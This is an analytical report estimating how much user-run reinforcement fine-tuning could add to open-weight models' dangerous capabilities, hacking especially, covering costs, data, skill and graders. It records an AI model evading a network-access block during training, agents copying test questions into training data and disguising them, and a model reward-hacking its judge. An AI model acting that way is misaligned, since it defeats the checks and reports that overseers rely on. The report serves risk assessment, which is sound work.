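Users who train models on their own tasks report gains of 4 to 40 points on a 100-point scale. Most of these figures come from companies that sell the training or from satisfied customers. The largest gain came on a job where the model mainly had to learn what one firm counts as a right answer, so that gain is a poor guide to how much training would improve a model's hacking.

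### OpenAI's showcase customers

In OpenAI's December 2024 demonstration, the model had to name the gene behind a patient's rare disease. Before training, o1-mini ranked the right gene first in about 17% of cases, and after training it did so in 31%. OpenAI reported 25% for o1, a larger model that had not been trained on the task. The 14-point gain is easy to interpret because OpenAI tested the same model before and after training.

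Many of the customer results released with the paid service in May 2025 are harder to interpret. VentureBeat listed six with figures, but without the number of training examples for any of them. The clearest is from SafetyKit, which enforces content moderation rules. Its model's F1 score rose from 86% to 90% in live use. F1 combines the share of flagged items that broke the rules with the share of rule-breaking items that the model caught.

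Accordance, which builds AI for tax work, reported a 39% improvement in accuracy according to VentureBeat, and a 40% increase in performance according to OpenAI. Neither source gave a starting score. If the model began at 50%, a relative gain of 39% would take it to 69.5%, while a gain of 39 percentage points would take it to 89%.

The other results are based on different kinds of comparison. Milo's model improved by 25 points on complicated scheduling problems, and Runloop's improved by 12% at writing code for the payment company Stripe. Harvey raised its model's F1 score for finding legal citations by 20%, matching GPT-4o, an older model. Ambience Healthcare's model scored 12 points higher than physicians at assigning medical billing codes, but o4-mini without fine-tuning might have beaten the physicians too.

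OpenAI also chose which customers to feature. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* sorts the early successes into writing code that must pass tests, extracting facts into a fixed format, and applying complicated rules. It advises customers to look for tasks on which experts agree and current models struggle. This is good advice, but it means the success stories come from tasks where training was most likely to help.

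### Less flattering results from the same service

People with less reason to advertise the service got mixed results. In *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, Jesson tested it on three public benchmarks in 2025 for TensorZero, which makes software for building applications on language models.

| Task | Reinforcement training of o4-mini | SFT of GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting names of people, places and organisations | Improved with 10 examples | Better still with all 127 available examples |
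| Jobs at a computer's command line | Improved with 2 recorded conversations | Got worse |
| Customer service with tools | Got worse | Did better than reinforcement |

For the first task, a judging model compared each answer with a reference and scored it on a five-point scale. Jesson then tested the trained model on 500 new texts, five times each. The two methods started from different models, so the table isn't a clean comparison, but the changes to o4-mini are still informative.

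The two command-line conversations supplied only 17 training prompts, which seems far too few to teach a model programming. The training more likely corrected bad habits. In a conversation that Jesson published, o4-mini tries to edit a file with a command that doesn't exist on the machine, and a few low rewards might be enough to discourage that. An evaluator could probably get some of the same improvement by writing clearer instructions.

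*Scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for AI forecasting* describes an attempt that failed to beat a simple baseline. The developer trained o4-mini on 979 examples made from 344 forecasting questions. Accuracy counted for 60% of the reward and the quality of the reasoning for 40%. In autumn 2025, the trained model entered a live tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting site, which was a strict test because nobody knew the answers yet.

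Across 35 questions, the trained system averaged 3.23 points and a system using ordinary o4-mini averaged 4.16, on a scale where random guessing scores 0. The trained system did better on the 9 numerical questions (14.59 against 9.25) and worse on the 26 yes-or-no questions (−0.70 against 2.40). Its lower overall average is weak evidence that training did harm. The trained system scored 77 points higher on one question, which shifted the difference between the averages by 2.2 points, more than twice the final gap. The two systems also used different software to research the questions and combine forecasts.

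### Bridgewater's document filter

The hedge fund Bridgewater has published a much more detailed account. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes how the fund's researchers trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, on six tasks that investors do every day, including deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor and finding where the boilerplate begins in an email.

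People who weren't investment experts first labeled the training data, and many of their labels were wrong. Bridgewater trained a model on these labels, then ran it on the same examples to find where its answers differed from the labels. A difference meant that either the example was hard or the label was wrong, so Bridgewater's own experts checked those cases. The researchers don't give the number of examples. They tested the final model on separate documents.

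Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model's average accuracy across the six tasks was 44.8%. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 73.5%, and an improved recipe to 84.7%. The best of the leading general models scored 78.2%, even with prompts that Bridgewater's experts helped write.

The improved recipe had three main changes:

- Each batch contained examples of only one task, and the tasks took turns.
- CISPO replaced the original method of weighting each token.
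- On-policy distillation penalised the model for drifting away from a teacher.

The teachers Bridgewater calls "strong" were earlier versions of the model being trained. Every 20 steps, the current version became the teacher if it had the best validation score so far, so the teacher added no knowledge from a better model. It kept training stable, while the labels supplied the information about right answers.

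The teacher still made a large difference, as accuracy fell to 72.4% when the researchers removed distillation from the full recipe. It also fell to 72.2% when they mixed the tasks within batches and to 74.6% when they removed CISPO. All three results are close to the 73.5% from ordinary GRPO, so the changes seem to work only in combination. A developer who uses a standard recipe to estimate what users could achieve could therefore get a result 11 points below what a more persistent user would get on the same data.

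Bridgewater's 40-point gain is harder to interpret because the researchers don't specify which prompt the untrained Qwen model received. General models averaged about 50% when the prompt only stated the task. Expert instructions, and in one case a better set of labels to choose from, raised them to the mid-70s. If Qwen received a simple prompt and would have benefited from a better one as much as the other models did, good prompts alone would have raised it to about 70%, and training would have added about 15 points.

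Another difficulty is that the model learned Bridgewater's own judgments. As PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street's Own Data Just Beat GPT* points out, the general models didn't lack financial knowledge. The right answers depended on how Bridgewater works, and The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that those answers were never public. General intelligence isn't enough for a model to work out which articles a particular fund finds interesting. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the fund's own version of the post, also credits its private labels.

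Hacking is different because whether an exploit works doesn't depend on anyone's taste. A model that fails to break into a system usually lacks skill or a fact about the system, and learning its user's preferences won't supply either. Bridgewater's result shows that users can pass on knowledge they struggle to put into words, but the size of its gain shouldn't be used to estimate gains in hacking.

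### Forecasting real events

Forecasting makes a better comparison because events determine the right answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, trained gpt-oss-120b on roughly 10,000 questions about whether something would happen by a certain date.

Mantic's software first researched each question and put a summary in the prompt. The model then described several ways the event could happen, and software turned these into a probability. The reward came from the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Two rollouts almost never give the same probability, so nearly every group of rollouts contained better and worse answers to learn from. Mantic needed only 8 rollouts per question.

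The test used new questions from a Metaculus tournament held in the second quarter of 2025. A forecaster who always predicts 50% scores 0, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. Further training did not improve the score.

The scale is logarithmic, so the gain is easier to picture as a probability. For a probability *p* given to what actually happened, the score is

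$$100 \times (1 + \log_2 p)$$

An average of 38.6 corresponds to a typical *p* of 65%, and an average of 45.8 to 69%. The improvement is modest but useful to a forecaster.

Mantic also trained the model without its research or its forecasting tools. That version gained only 3 points, compared with 7 for the fully equipped model, and never reached the score the equipped model had before training. The research and tools raised the score more than training the bare model did, and they also seem to have made training more effective. An evaluator who does a trial training run on a model without tools could therefore underestimate *g*.

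Some of the gain may come from facts the model picked up in training about events during the tournament. The training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, so they cover the same months as the tournament. The tournament questions were new to the model, but the research for a training question from late 2025 could easily mention what had happened that spring. Testing only on events after the last training question would rule this out.

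Academic work supports the general result. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and news headlines. The trained model matched or beat o1's forecasts, and its probabilities became much better calibrated, meaning that events it assigned a 70% probability happened closer to 70% of the time. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model, trained on questions generated from daily news, forecast as well as gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times larger.

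A model can beat a famous one after only a small gain from training. The model card for *Golf-Forecaster*, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained on 3,178 questions about professional golf, includes the claim that it "Beats GPT-5". On 855 later questions, its average Brier score was 0.207, compared with 0.218 for GPT-5 (lower is better). Before this training, gpt-oss-120b also scored 0.218, so it was already level with GPT-5, and training improved its score by 0.011. All three models did only slightly better than always answering 50%, which would score 0.25.

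### Better starting models learn faster

The gain from a given amount of training also depends on the starting model. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Small, a successor to its Inkling-Small, in November 2026. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the company's test of both models on an investment analysis task built from public earnings calls. After 75 steps of reinforcement training, the new model reached the level the old one reached after 200, and it ended at a higher level.

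The comparison was fairly careful. The company trained both models with the same data, algorithm and number of steps, searched for a good learning rate for each, and averaged the results over three runs. But the new model is bigger, with 17 billion parameters active for each token instead of 12 billion. If the computation per step rises in proportion and the answers are equally long, 75 steps of the new model need about as much computation as 106 steps of the old one. The new model would still need only roughly half the computation to reach the same score.

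This matters when a developer estimates *g* on one model and reuses the estimate for its successor. The successor usually starts with a higher score, which shrinks the margin, and if it also learns faster, the old estimate will be too low. The developer therefore needs to measure *g* again for each generation, even if the training method hasn't changed.

In one demonstration from the same release, reinforcement training made a model worse. Inkling 2 Small had to train a much smaller Qwen model to predict things like the weather and visits to Wikipedia pages. It found that reinforcement training made the forecasts overconfident and less accurate, so it submitted a version trained with supervised fine-tuning instead. That version's errors on later data were about 15% smaller than the original Qwen model's.

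### Cursor's models built on Kimi

Most customers train a small adapter for one job, but Cursor made Composer 2 by running large-scale reinforcement training on Kimi K2.5. According to *XAI and Cursor Strategy to Catch Up and Beat Anthropic in Coding* (2026), Composer 2.5 also started from a Kimi model and went through heavy reinforcement training.

Cursor tests models on its own benchmark, CursorBench, a set of vaguely worded, multi-file programming tasks from real users. In the July 2026 version, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%. At their highest listed settings, GPT-5.5 scored 64.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63.8%, and both cost several times as much per task as Composer 2.5. Claude Fable 5 was well ahead at 72.9%.

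These scores compare Composer with other companies' products, so they don't measure how much Cursor improved the model it started from. The ranking is partial evidence of that improvement, because Composer 2.5 placed above Kimi K2.7 Code, a later coding model from Kimi's own developer, Moonshot. On its own users' tasks, Cursor got better results from Kimi than Moonshot did with its newer version. Cursor's extra training on code probably explains some of that lead, and it probably also helps that Cursor knows its benchmark and users better than other developers do.

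Cursor may not remain a downstream user for long. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026. Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, reports that Cursor has told two US House committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. Cursor had already begun training its own model from scratch.

### How to read the gains

Companies can make the same result look large or small by choosing how to express it. The table lists four cases with known scores before and after training. The last column shows the gain as a fraction of the difference between the starting score and 100.

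| Case | Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain | Share of the distance to 100 covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyKit, moderation (F1) | 86 | 90 | 4 | 5% | 29% |
| OpenAI, disease genes | 17 | 31 | 14 | 82% | 17% |
| Bridgewater, documents | 44.8 | 84.7 | 39.9 | 89% | 72% |
| Mantic, forecasts | 38.6 | 45.8 | 7.2 | 19% | 12% |

SafetyKit's gain is the smallest in points, but it covers more of the remaining distance to a perfect score than OpenAI's gene result or Mantic's. Bridgewater reports that its model makes 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best general model, equivalent to a lead of 6.5 points. For a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the gain in points is usually the most useful measure, because the developer has to compare it with the distance to a threshold on the same test.

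The choice of baseline matters even more. A careful evaluator measures *s* with good prompts and tools. If a customer measures its gain from a badly prompted model, part of that gain is already in *s*, and adding the whole gain to *s* would count that part twice. The right baseline is the model before fine-tuning, with the best prompt and tools anyone could find. Mantic came close, since its starting model already had all the research and tools. Most of the launch customers didn't publish a starting score.

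Selective reporting is a serious problem for a business deciding whether to buy training. Thinking Machines Lab writes that its customers' models beat leading general models, but its examples come from "publicly disclosed results", and a customer whose training failed has little reason to disclose that. The typical gain is surely smaller than the published ones.

It is less of a problem for inability claims, which depend on the best result any user could get, however many others fail. Published gains may even understate that best result. Bridgewater was aiming for the 80% accuracy its investors wanted, and found 84.7% good enough for daily work. Customers generally stop when the product is good enough, while someone training a model for an attack might keep going.

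Most of the gains are narrow, or at least nobody has shown otherwise. Bridgewater's *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) gives the example of a Databricks model that was trained to write database queries and beats much larger models at that task. The 8-billion-parameter news forecaster is an exception, since it also made fewer false statements on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A narrow gain is still a concern if it helps with the step of an attack that was holding the user back.

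General models sometimes catch up with specialised ones quickly. Fable 5 beat Composer 2.5 by almost 10 points on Cursor's own benchmark, but on Bridgewater's tasks GPT-5.4 was only marginally more accurate than GPT-5.2, as one would expect if the models lacked private information. Better software around a model can also compete with training. OpenAI's *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* describes a tax-preparation system that improved through practitioners' corrections, records of its past work and changes made with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of returns with at least 75% of their fields right rose from a quarter at launch to 86% within six weeks.

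If a newer general model does the job as well as the one a company fine-tuned, the company has wasted its money on training. As for safety, the newer model may come with filters and monitoring that a privately trained open-weight model lacks, but if its weights are public, it also gives the next user a better starting point for fine-tuning.

The cases most relevant to hacking are Cursor's models and Jesson's command-line test, because both involve long computer tasks where software can check the result. But Cursor's scores don't isolate the effect of reinforcement, and Jesson used only two conversations, so a developer can't get a value of *g* for cyberattacks from either.

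## The data, money and skill required

A user who wants gains like these needs suitable tasks, money, and someone who can run the training. The amounts depend heavily on the kind of run. In a narrow run, the user gives a hosted service some short questions and a grader, and the job finishes within hours for a few hundred dollars. A large agent run trains the model on long tasks that involve using tools. It occupies hundreds or thousands of chips for days and can cost more than a million dollars. AI agents can already do much of the technical work in a narrow run, so preparing the tasks is now the hardest part for many users.

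### Tasks of the right difficulty

OpenAI told customers to start with several dozen to a few hundred examples, and to build a larger set only if the method looked useful. Its service accepted up to 50,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. Among the users in the previous section, Jesson saw an improvement with 10 examples, while Mantic used roughly 10,000.

Writing a few hundred questions isn't very hard, because the user doesn't have to write worked solutions. It is harder to find questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, as GRPO requires. Questions that are too easy are as little use as ones that are too hard. If the model succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts, the chance that a group of 8 rollouts contains both a success and a failure is

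$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 99% when the success rate is 50%, but only 34% when it is 5% or 95%.

Microsoft and Hugging Face selected tasks this way for a project that trains agents to do office work such as handling retail orders, travel bookings and IT requests. In *ThinkingBox*, Microsoft's post on the project, Jaloza (2026) describes a grader that bases rewards on whether the company's database is correct once the agent has finished. According to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary from a Korean developer community, the team ran Qwen3.8-27B several times on each candidate task and kept only the 187 with mixed results.

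Fifty steps of GRPO on those 187 tasks raised the model's success rate on a separate set of 507 tasks from 51.7% to 60.8%. The number it completed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, but the number it completed at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446. The training therefore made the model more reliable without widening the range of tasks it could do.

The supply of useful tasks shrinks as the model learns. In the same figures, 415 of the 507 tasks had mixed results before training and only 339 did afterwards, mostly because the model had mastered the others. To continue training, a user has to find harder tasks.

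This was also an easy case, because the model already succeeded about half the time before training. Someone training a model for an attack that it almost always fails would find few tasks that it sometimes completes and sometimes fails. They would have to write easier versions or break the attack into parts, which takes knowledge of the subject. Microsoft released the training code with 39 sample tasks but withheld the 187 it had used, so anyone who wants to repeat the training has to build their own.

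### Environments to practise in

When a model is trained to answer short questions, the training data is a text file. Training an agent requires an environment, a working system that the agent can act on. Each rollout needs its own copy of the environment, starting in the same state and isolated from the others, along with a program that carries out the agent's actions and another that checks the result.

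Existing software can sometimes serve as both the environment and the grader, as a live Postgres database did in Bansal (2026), *Training a 4B model to produce 81% faster query plans than Postgres*. The model suggested how to carry out a query, Postgres ran it that way, and the reward depended on how long it took compared with Postgres's default plan. In one example, the default plan took 118 milliseconds. A suggested plan that took 74 milliseconds earned a reward of +0.47, and one that took 163 earned −0.32. These rewards match the natural logarithm of the speed-up, so halving the speed loses as much reward as doubling it gains. One developer could do this because Postgres is free, runs on an ordinary computer and times its own queries.

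Most real systems are less convenient, and the closed services were a poor place to train on them. OpenAI's version handled only one question and one answer at a time, so the model couldn't interact with an outside system. On Microsoft's version, a customer's grading code gets one processor core, 2 gigabytes of memory, two minutes and no network access. That is enough to check a sum, but not to run a copy of a company's network. Anyone who wants to train a model to attack such a network needs an open-weight model, and either their own hardware or a service that lets the customer run the environments.

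At a large scale, building environments becomes a major engineering project. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports training on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. In the model's main reinforcement run, half of the rollouts took more than 8 minutes and one in a hundred took more than 4 hours, according to 凤凰网. The model also got around a block on network access by going through an outside service that its search tool could reach. After a monitor detected this, the company paused the run, strengthened the infrastructure, removed the environments that needed the internet, and added a check before each tool call.

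### The price of a narrow run

OpenAI's sample log contains enough detail to price a small job.

1. The logged step produced about 501 graded answers. Twenty such steps produce about 10,000.
2. The step took 731.5 seconds, so twenty take about 4.1 hours.
3. At launch, OpenAI charged $100 per hour of training, as VentureBeat reported. The job would therefore cost about $406, or 4 cents per answer.

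This estimate may be slightly too high, since 102 seconds of the step went on validation, which the service may not run at every step. Without validation, the total is $350. OpenAI billed separately for the judging model, which processed about 4 million tokens over the whole job and probably added tens of dollars. Customers who shared their training data with OpenAI got a 50% discount.

Tinker charges by the token, at a different rate for each model. The answers in the log averaged 3,376 tokens, for a total of about 33.8 million. The model generates each token and then trains on it. The table uses the prices in Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* from mid-November 2026.

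| Model | Parameters | Generating and training, per million tokens | Cost of the sample job |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | $0.85 | $29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | $1.58 | $53 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | $2.50 | $85 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | $8.58 | $290 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | $26.73 | $904 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | $57.00 | $1,928 |

The estimates should be roughly right, although they leave out the prompts and validation, and another model might write longer answers than o4-mini did. A small reinforcement run on Kimi K3.1 Pro costs less than $2,000. That model is much larger than any on Tinker at the service's first anniversary, and in early November it had the highest score of any open-weight model on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

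A real project needs several runs because the first attempts usually have flaws. Ten jobs like the one in the log would have cost about $4,000 on OpenAI's service. Microsoft's service pauses automatically when training and grading reach $5,000, which is the cost of about twelve such jobs at OpenAI's launch rate. The customer can then use the latest version of the model or resume the job with no further limit on cost.

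### The price of a large run

Long tasks cost more because the model writes more in each rollout and rereads the growing conversation at every turn. If a user trains on 10,000 rollouts of 50 turns each, and the model writes 1,000 tokens per turn, there are 500 million tokens to generate and train on. The model also rereads about 12 billion tokens, which Tinker bills at a steep discount. In total, this costs about $43,000 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and $1,600 for Inkling 2 Small, excluding tool output and the machines that run the environments.

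More ambitious runs use many more rollouts. OpenRSI, a research community that designs tests for AI research agents, has a task that uses reinforcement learning to train a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model in five fields. It allows 20,864 hours on H100 chips for one run. An H100 rents for about $2.50 to $3 an hour, so the full allowance would cost between $52,000 and $63,000.

Thinking Machines Lab's main reinforcement run for Inkling 2 Small used 2,048 chips for 9 days and produced over 17 million rollouts, about 1,700 times as many as OpenAI's sample job. The run would cost between $1.1 million and $1.3 million at H100 prices, and probably more on the newer chips the company uses. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be dangerous, it also assumed a seven-figure budget for the capable adversary it was imitating.

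Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that the resources required are rapidly making complete post-training at the frontier less accessible, and compares the situation to pretraining at the start of 2023. He is right about the complete process, and the Inkling run supports his claim. But a downstream user doesn't have to repeat that process. The developer of an open-weight model has already paid for the general training, so an attacker who wants one skill only has to pay for the last part of the training.

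### Small adapters are enough

Adapters further reduce the hardware needed. Full training usually takes about ten times as many chips as generating text with the same model, because it stores extra numbers for every weight. Thinking Machines points out that training an adapter takes only slightly more hardware than generating text, so anyone with enough hardware to run a model has nearly enough to train an adapter for it.

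Thinking Machines found that tiny adapters matched full reinforcement training on mathematics problems, and its argument extends to larger runs. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, or about 5.3 million rollouts. At one bit each, the rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, which a small adapter could store. Thinking Machines predicts that an adapter could reproduce R1-Zero's results, though it hasn't done the experiment. The guide to TRL, Hugging Face's free training library, has instructions for repeating the smaller experiments. According to the guide, training an adapter takes about 67% of the compute that full training uses.

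Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change a model's weights in structurally different ways. Two models with the same score on the training task may therefore behave differently on other tasks. That matters to someone who wants a good general model, but much less to someone who wants a high score on one kind of attack.

Adapters need the right settings. The best learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is about ten times higher for an adapter than for full training. Much early advice recommended adapters that cover only the model's attention layers, but these do clearly worse than adapters that cover the other layers too. A user who copies settings from an old recipe could easily conclude that the method doesn't work.

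### What takes skill

A hosted service handles most of the engineering. Microsoft's, for example, chooses the training settings based on the customer's data unless the customer overrides them. The customer still has to design the grader, which is easy to get wrong.

One early user of OpenAI's service trained o4-mini to write jokes on about 300 topics. A judging model scored each joke for humour and relevance, and the reward was the product of the two scores. When asked for a joke about machine ethics, the trained model crammed in the names of half a dozen ethical theories and proposals. The judging model seems to have counted every name as relevant. The reward rose only slightly, and the jokes weren't very funny.

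Microsoft tells customers to suspect reward hacking if the rewards on the training and validation prompts diverge. This check helps catch a model that has memorised its training prompts, but the same grader scores both sets, so a flaw like the one in the joke grader can raise both rewards together. Someone has to read the answers to catch such a flaw. This takes no expertise when the answers are jokes, but it takes a chemist to notice that a plausible synthesis wouldn't work.

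Learning by trial and error was also slow on OpenAI's service. The same user ran nearly the smallest job possible, with 14 training prompts and 6 for validation. It took two hours, although the training should have taken about 20 minutes. The default limit was four jobs a day. A user with their own training loop can work faster but has more to diagnose. A problem with the learning rate, the grader, the difficulty of the tasks or the code can produce the same flat line on a chart. Bridgewater's 11-point improvement over ordinary GRPO, on the same data, gives some idea of what an experienced team can add.

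### How far agents can replace that skill

In the forecasting demonstration from the previous section, Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned the small Qwen model by itself in 4 hours and 17 minutes, spending $426 of a $500 budget. It wrote its own test and prepared the data. It also noticed that eight of its forecasts used the same random seed and corrected the error. It gave up on reinforcement when the results got worse, as a competent engineer would have done.

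*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested this ability more systematically. It gave each agent a base model with at most 4 billion parameters, a benchmark to improve on, internet access, and ten hours on one H100, but no starter code or training data. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 raised a Gemma model's score on a programming test from 0% to 37.3%. Its first attempt ran out of time after almost six hours, so it cut the training data to a tenth and tried again. It then tracked down a missing file that was stopping the trained model from loading. The agent cost $4.62 to run, and the H100 cost up to $30.

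Across four base models and seven benchmarks, the best agent in March 2026 averaged 23.2%, while the developers' own finished versions of those models averaged 51.1%. The base models alone scored 7.5%, but comparing against that score exaggerates what the agents achieved, because base models often lose marks for badly formatted answers. With a few examples in the prompt, the base models scored 18.1%.

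The agents did much better on narrow goals. One of them trained a Gemma model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's own version scored 67%. The agent, like an attacker, needed to improve only one skill, while Google was building a general-purpose model.

Scores have since risen quickly. In a *TrainExplorer* (2026) test on Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5%, against 44.8% for the official version. Codex closed 79% of the gap between the untrained model and the official one, while the best agent in March closed 36%, averaged over all four models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised scores by giving agents a more structured way to search for data or plan experiments. It also trains agents directly on post-training tasks.

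Open-weight agents are close behind. On a recent version of PostTrainBench, Thinking Machines Lab lists GLM-5.3-Flash at 36.8% and Inkling 2 Small at 31.9%. A company that hosts a closed agent could refuse to help a customer train a model for hacking, but no host can refuse when the agent runs on the user's own machines.

These tests provide less evidence about reinforcement than about fine-tuning in general. Every agent in the March test relied mainly on SFT, and only the Claude agents tried reinforcement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used GRPO on a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on 3%, always after some supervised training and with a simple check for the right answer. The agents trained small models on skills with plenty of public data, so the results don't show whether an agent could build a realistic hacking environment or keep a large run stable for a week.

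Agents also cheat. Rank and colleagues flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs for contamination, which included copying test questions into the training data. In one case the agent changed only the function names in the copied problems. A user who can't check such work may end up with a model that has an excellent score but no new ability. Users therefore still need skill, but more to judge the result than to run the training.

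### Who is held back by what

An amateur can afford a narrow training run and can get an agent to set it up. The main obstacle is creating the tasks. Someone who knows little about network security can't write graded exercises at the right level, and can't tell a working attack from a fake one that the grader accepted. More money would help only if it paid for that expertise.

A security professional, by contrast, can write the exercises, build practice systems and recognise a real success. Until recently, they would also have needed a machine learning engineer. Hosted training and coding agents have removed much of that need for narrow runs, and this group's options have probably grown the most. Their main constraint is now the time it takes to build enough environments.

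Money matters most to small groups that already have both kinds of expertise, such as a start-up or a well-organised criminal gang. They can afford runs that cost tens of thousands of dollars, but probably not one that costs a million, and they can't afford many failed attempts at larger runs. A state or a large company can pay for the runs and hire the experts. Its main limits are the open-weight models available to start from and how much reinforcement fine-tuning can add to them.

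These barriers may not stop every attacker. Building environments is the most difficult part of the job, but an attacker could skip it by copying them, with almost no work, from a public collection made for research or for testing models.

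## Which tasks can be graded automatically

A user can copy environments and rent computing power, but reinforcement fine-tuning also needs a grader that recognises success. Some dangerous skills are much easier to grade than others. Wei, an AI researcher, argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train a model to do it. If he is right, users can improve a model's hacking much more than its laboratory work, and developers need a different allowance for later gains (*g*) in each area.

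Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The score closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- The score can rank solutions, rather than only passing or failing them.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a similar argument in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. He adds that a model can only practise in an environment that somebody can reset after each attempt.

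Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved them. This evidence is limited because researchers rarely adopt benchmarks that are hard to check, as Wei points out. We would see much the same results if models could also learn tasks that can't be checked. His explanation is more convincing: quick, accurate checks let a model take many training steps and learn a lot from each.

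### Five kinds of grader

The table orders graders by how useful they are for training. Physical experiments are often the most trustworthy, but they come last because they are slow.

| Grader | Harmless example | Time per answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | A program runs the model's code against tests | Seconds | The tests may miss part of the task |
| Simulator | Software predicts how a bridge design will carry a load | Seconds to hours | The prediction may be wrong |
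| Reference answer | A judging model compares an exam answer with an expert's | Seconds | Somebody must already know the answer |
| Rubric | A judging model checks medical advice against a list of criteria | Seconds | The judge makes mistakes, and the list leaves things out |
| Physical experiment | A laboratory measures how much protein a mixture produces | Hours to weeks | Each round of training has to wait for results |

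In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that simple rules could check the answers to 60.3% of mathematics exam problems, but only 45.4% of questions from a wider range of subjects. A judging model can grade answers to many of the other questions if it has an expert's answer to compare them with. On college-level questions in subjects including medicine and chemistry, two judging models agreed almost perfectly on which answers were right, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) above 0.88. This suggests that grading against a good reference answer is close to a solved problem, although the figure covers all the subjects together and two judges can make the same mistake.

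Nobody can write a reference answer for a problem that nobody has solved, but a simulator can score new solutions. In AI research, for example, testing an idea properly means training a model, which is expensive. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a cheaper method, in which a second model predicts how much each idea would help and the prediction is used as the reward.

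*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions against more than 2,600 records of real experiments. Giving the predictor lessons from earlier experiments improved its ranking of new ideas, raising the correlation with the true ranking by 0.27. This could help more than switching models or allowing longer reasoning. A good simulator therefore depends on someone first running many real experiments.

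### Security and laboratory work

The main risk areas differ in how much of the skill a quick check can cover.

| Risk area | What software can check quickly | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Whether an attack on a practice system worked | Whether it would get past alert defenders |
| AI research | Whether a small trained model improved | Whether the idea works at full scale |
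| Biology and chemistry | Whether a written answer matches an expert's | Whether a person could do the work in a laboratory |
| Political influence | Whether a judging model finds a text persuasive | Whether a real audience changes its mind |
| Nuclear weapons | Whether a calculation is right | Whether anyone could get the material and facilities |

Computer security tasks have the best automatic graders because the work takes place on computers. A practice system can record whether an attack succeeded, and its owner can restore it for the next attempt. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of realistic practice networks, automatically checks an agent's reported results against evidence from the running system. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports that even small computing budgets substantially improved agents' results, particularly where one attempt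 did not affect the next.

Models have also improved quickly at hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models were well above that trend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes cyber's lead over other risk areas partly to training that favours easily checked skills. That is plausible, but models have also trained on an enormous amount of code, so the trend alone can't show how much automatic grading contributed.

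Even in security, automatic grading captures only part of the skill. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests that go beyond capture-the-flag challenges and include defenders who fight back. A model trained only on undefended systems may learn to attack in ways that are easy to detect, because it was never penalised for getting caught.

In biology and chemistry, evaluators mostly use text questions as a substitute for laboratory work. The test suite in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) has models solve security challenges and produce working results, but its chemical and biological tasks test knowledge, diagnosis and the design of procedures. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes questions about hazardous knowledge as the most mature way to test the safety of AI research agents.

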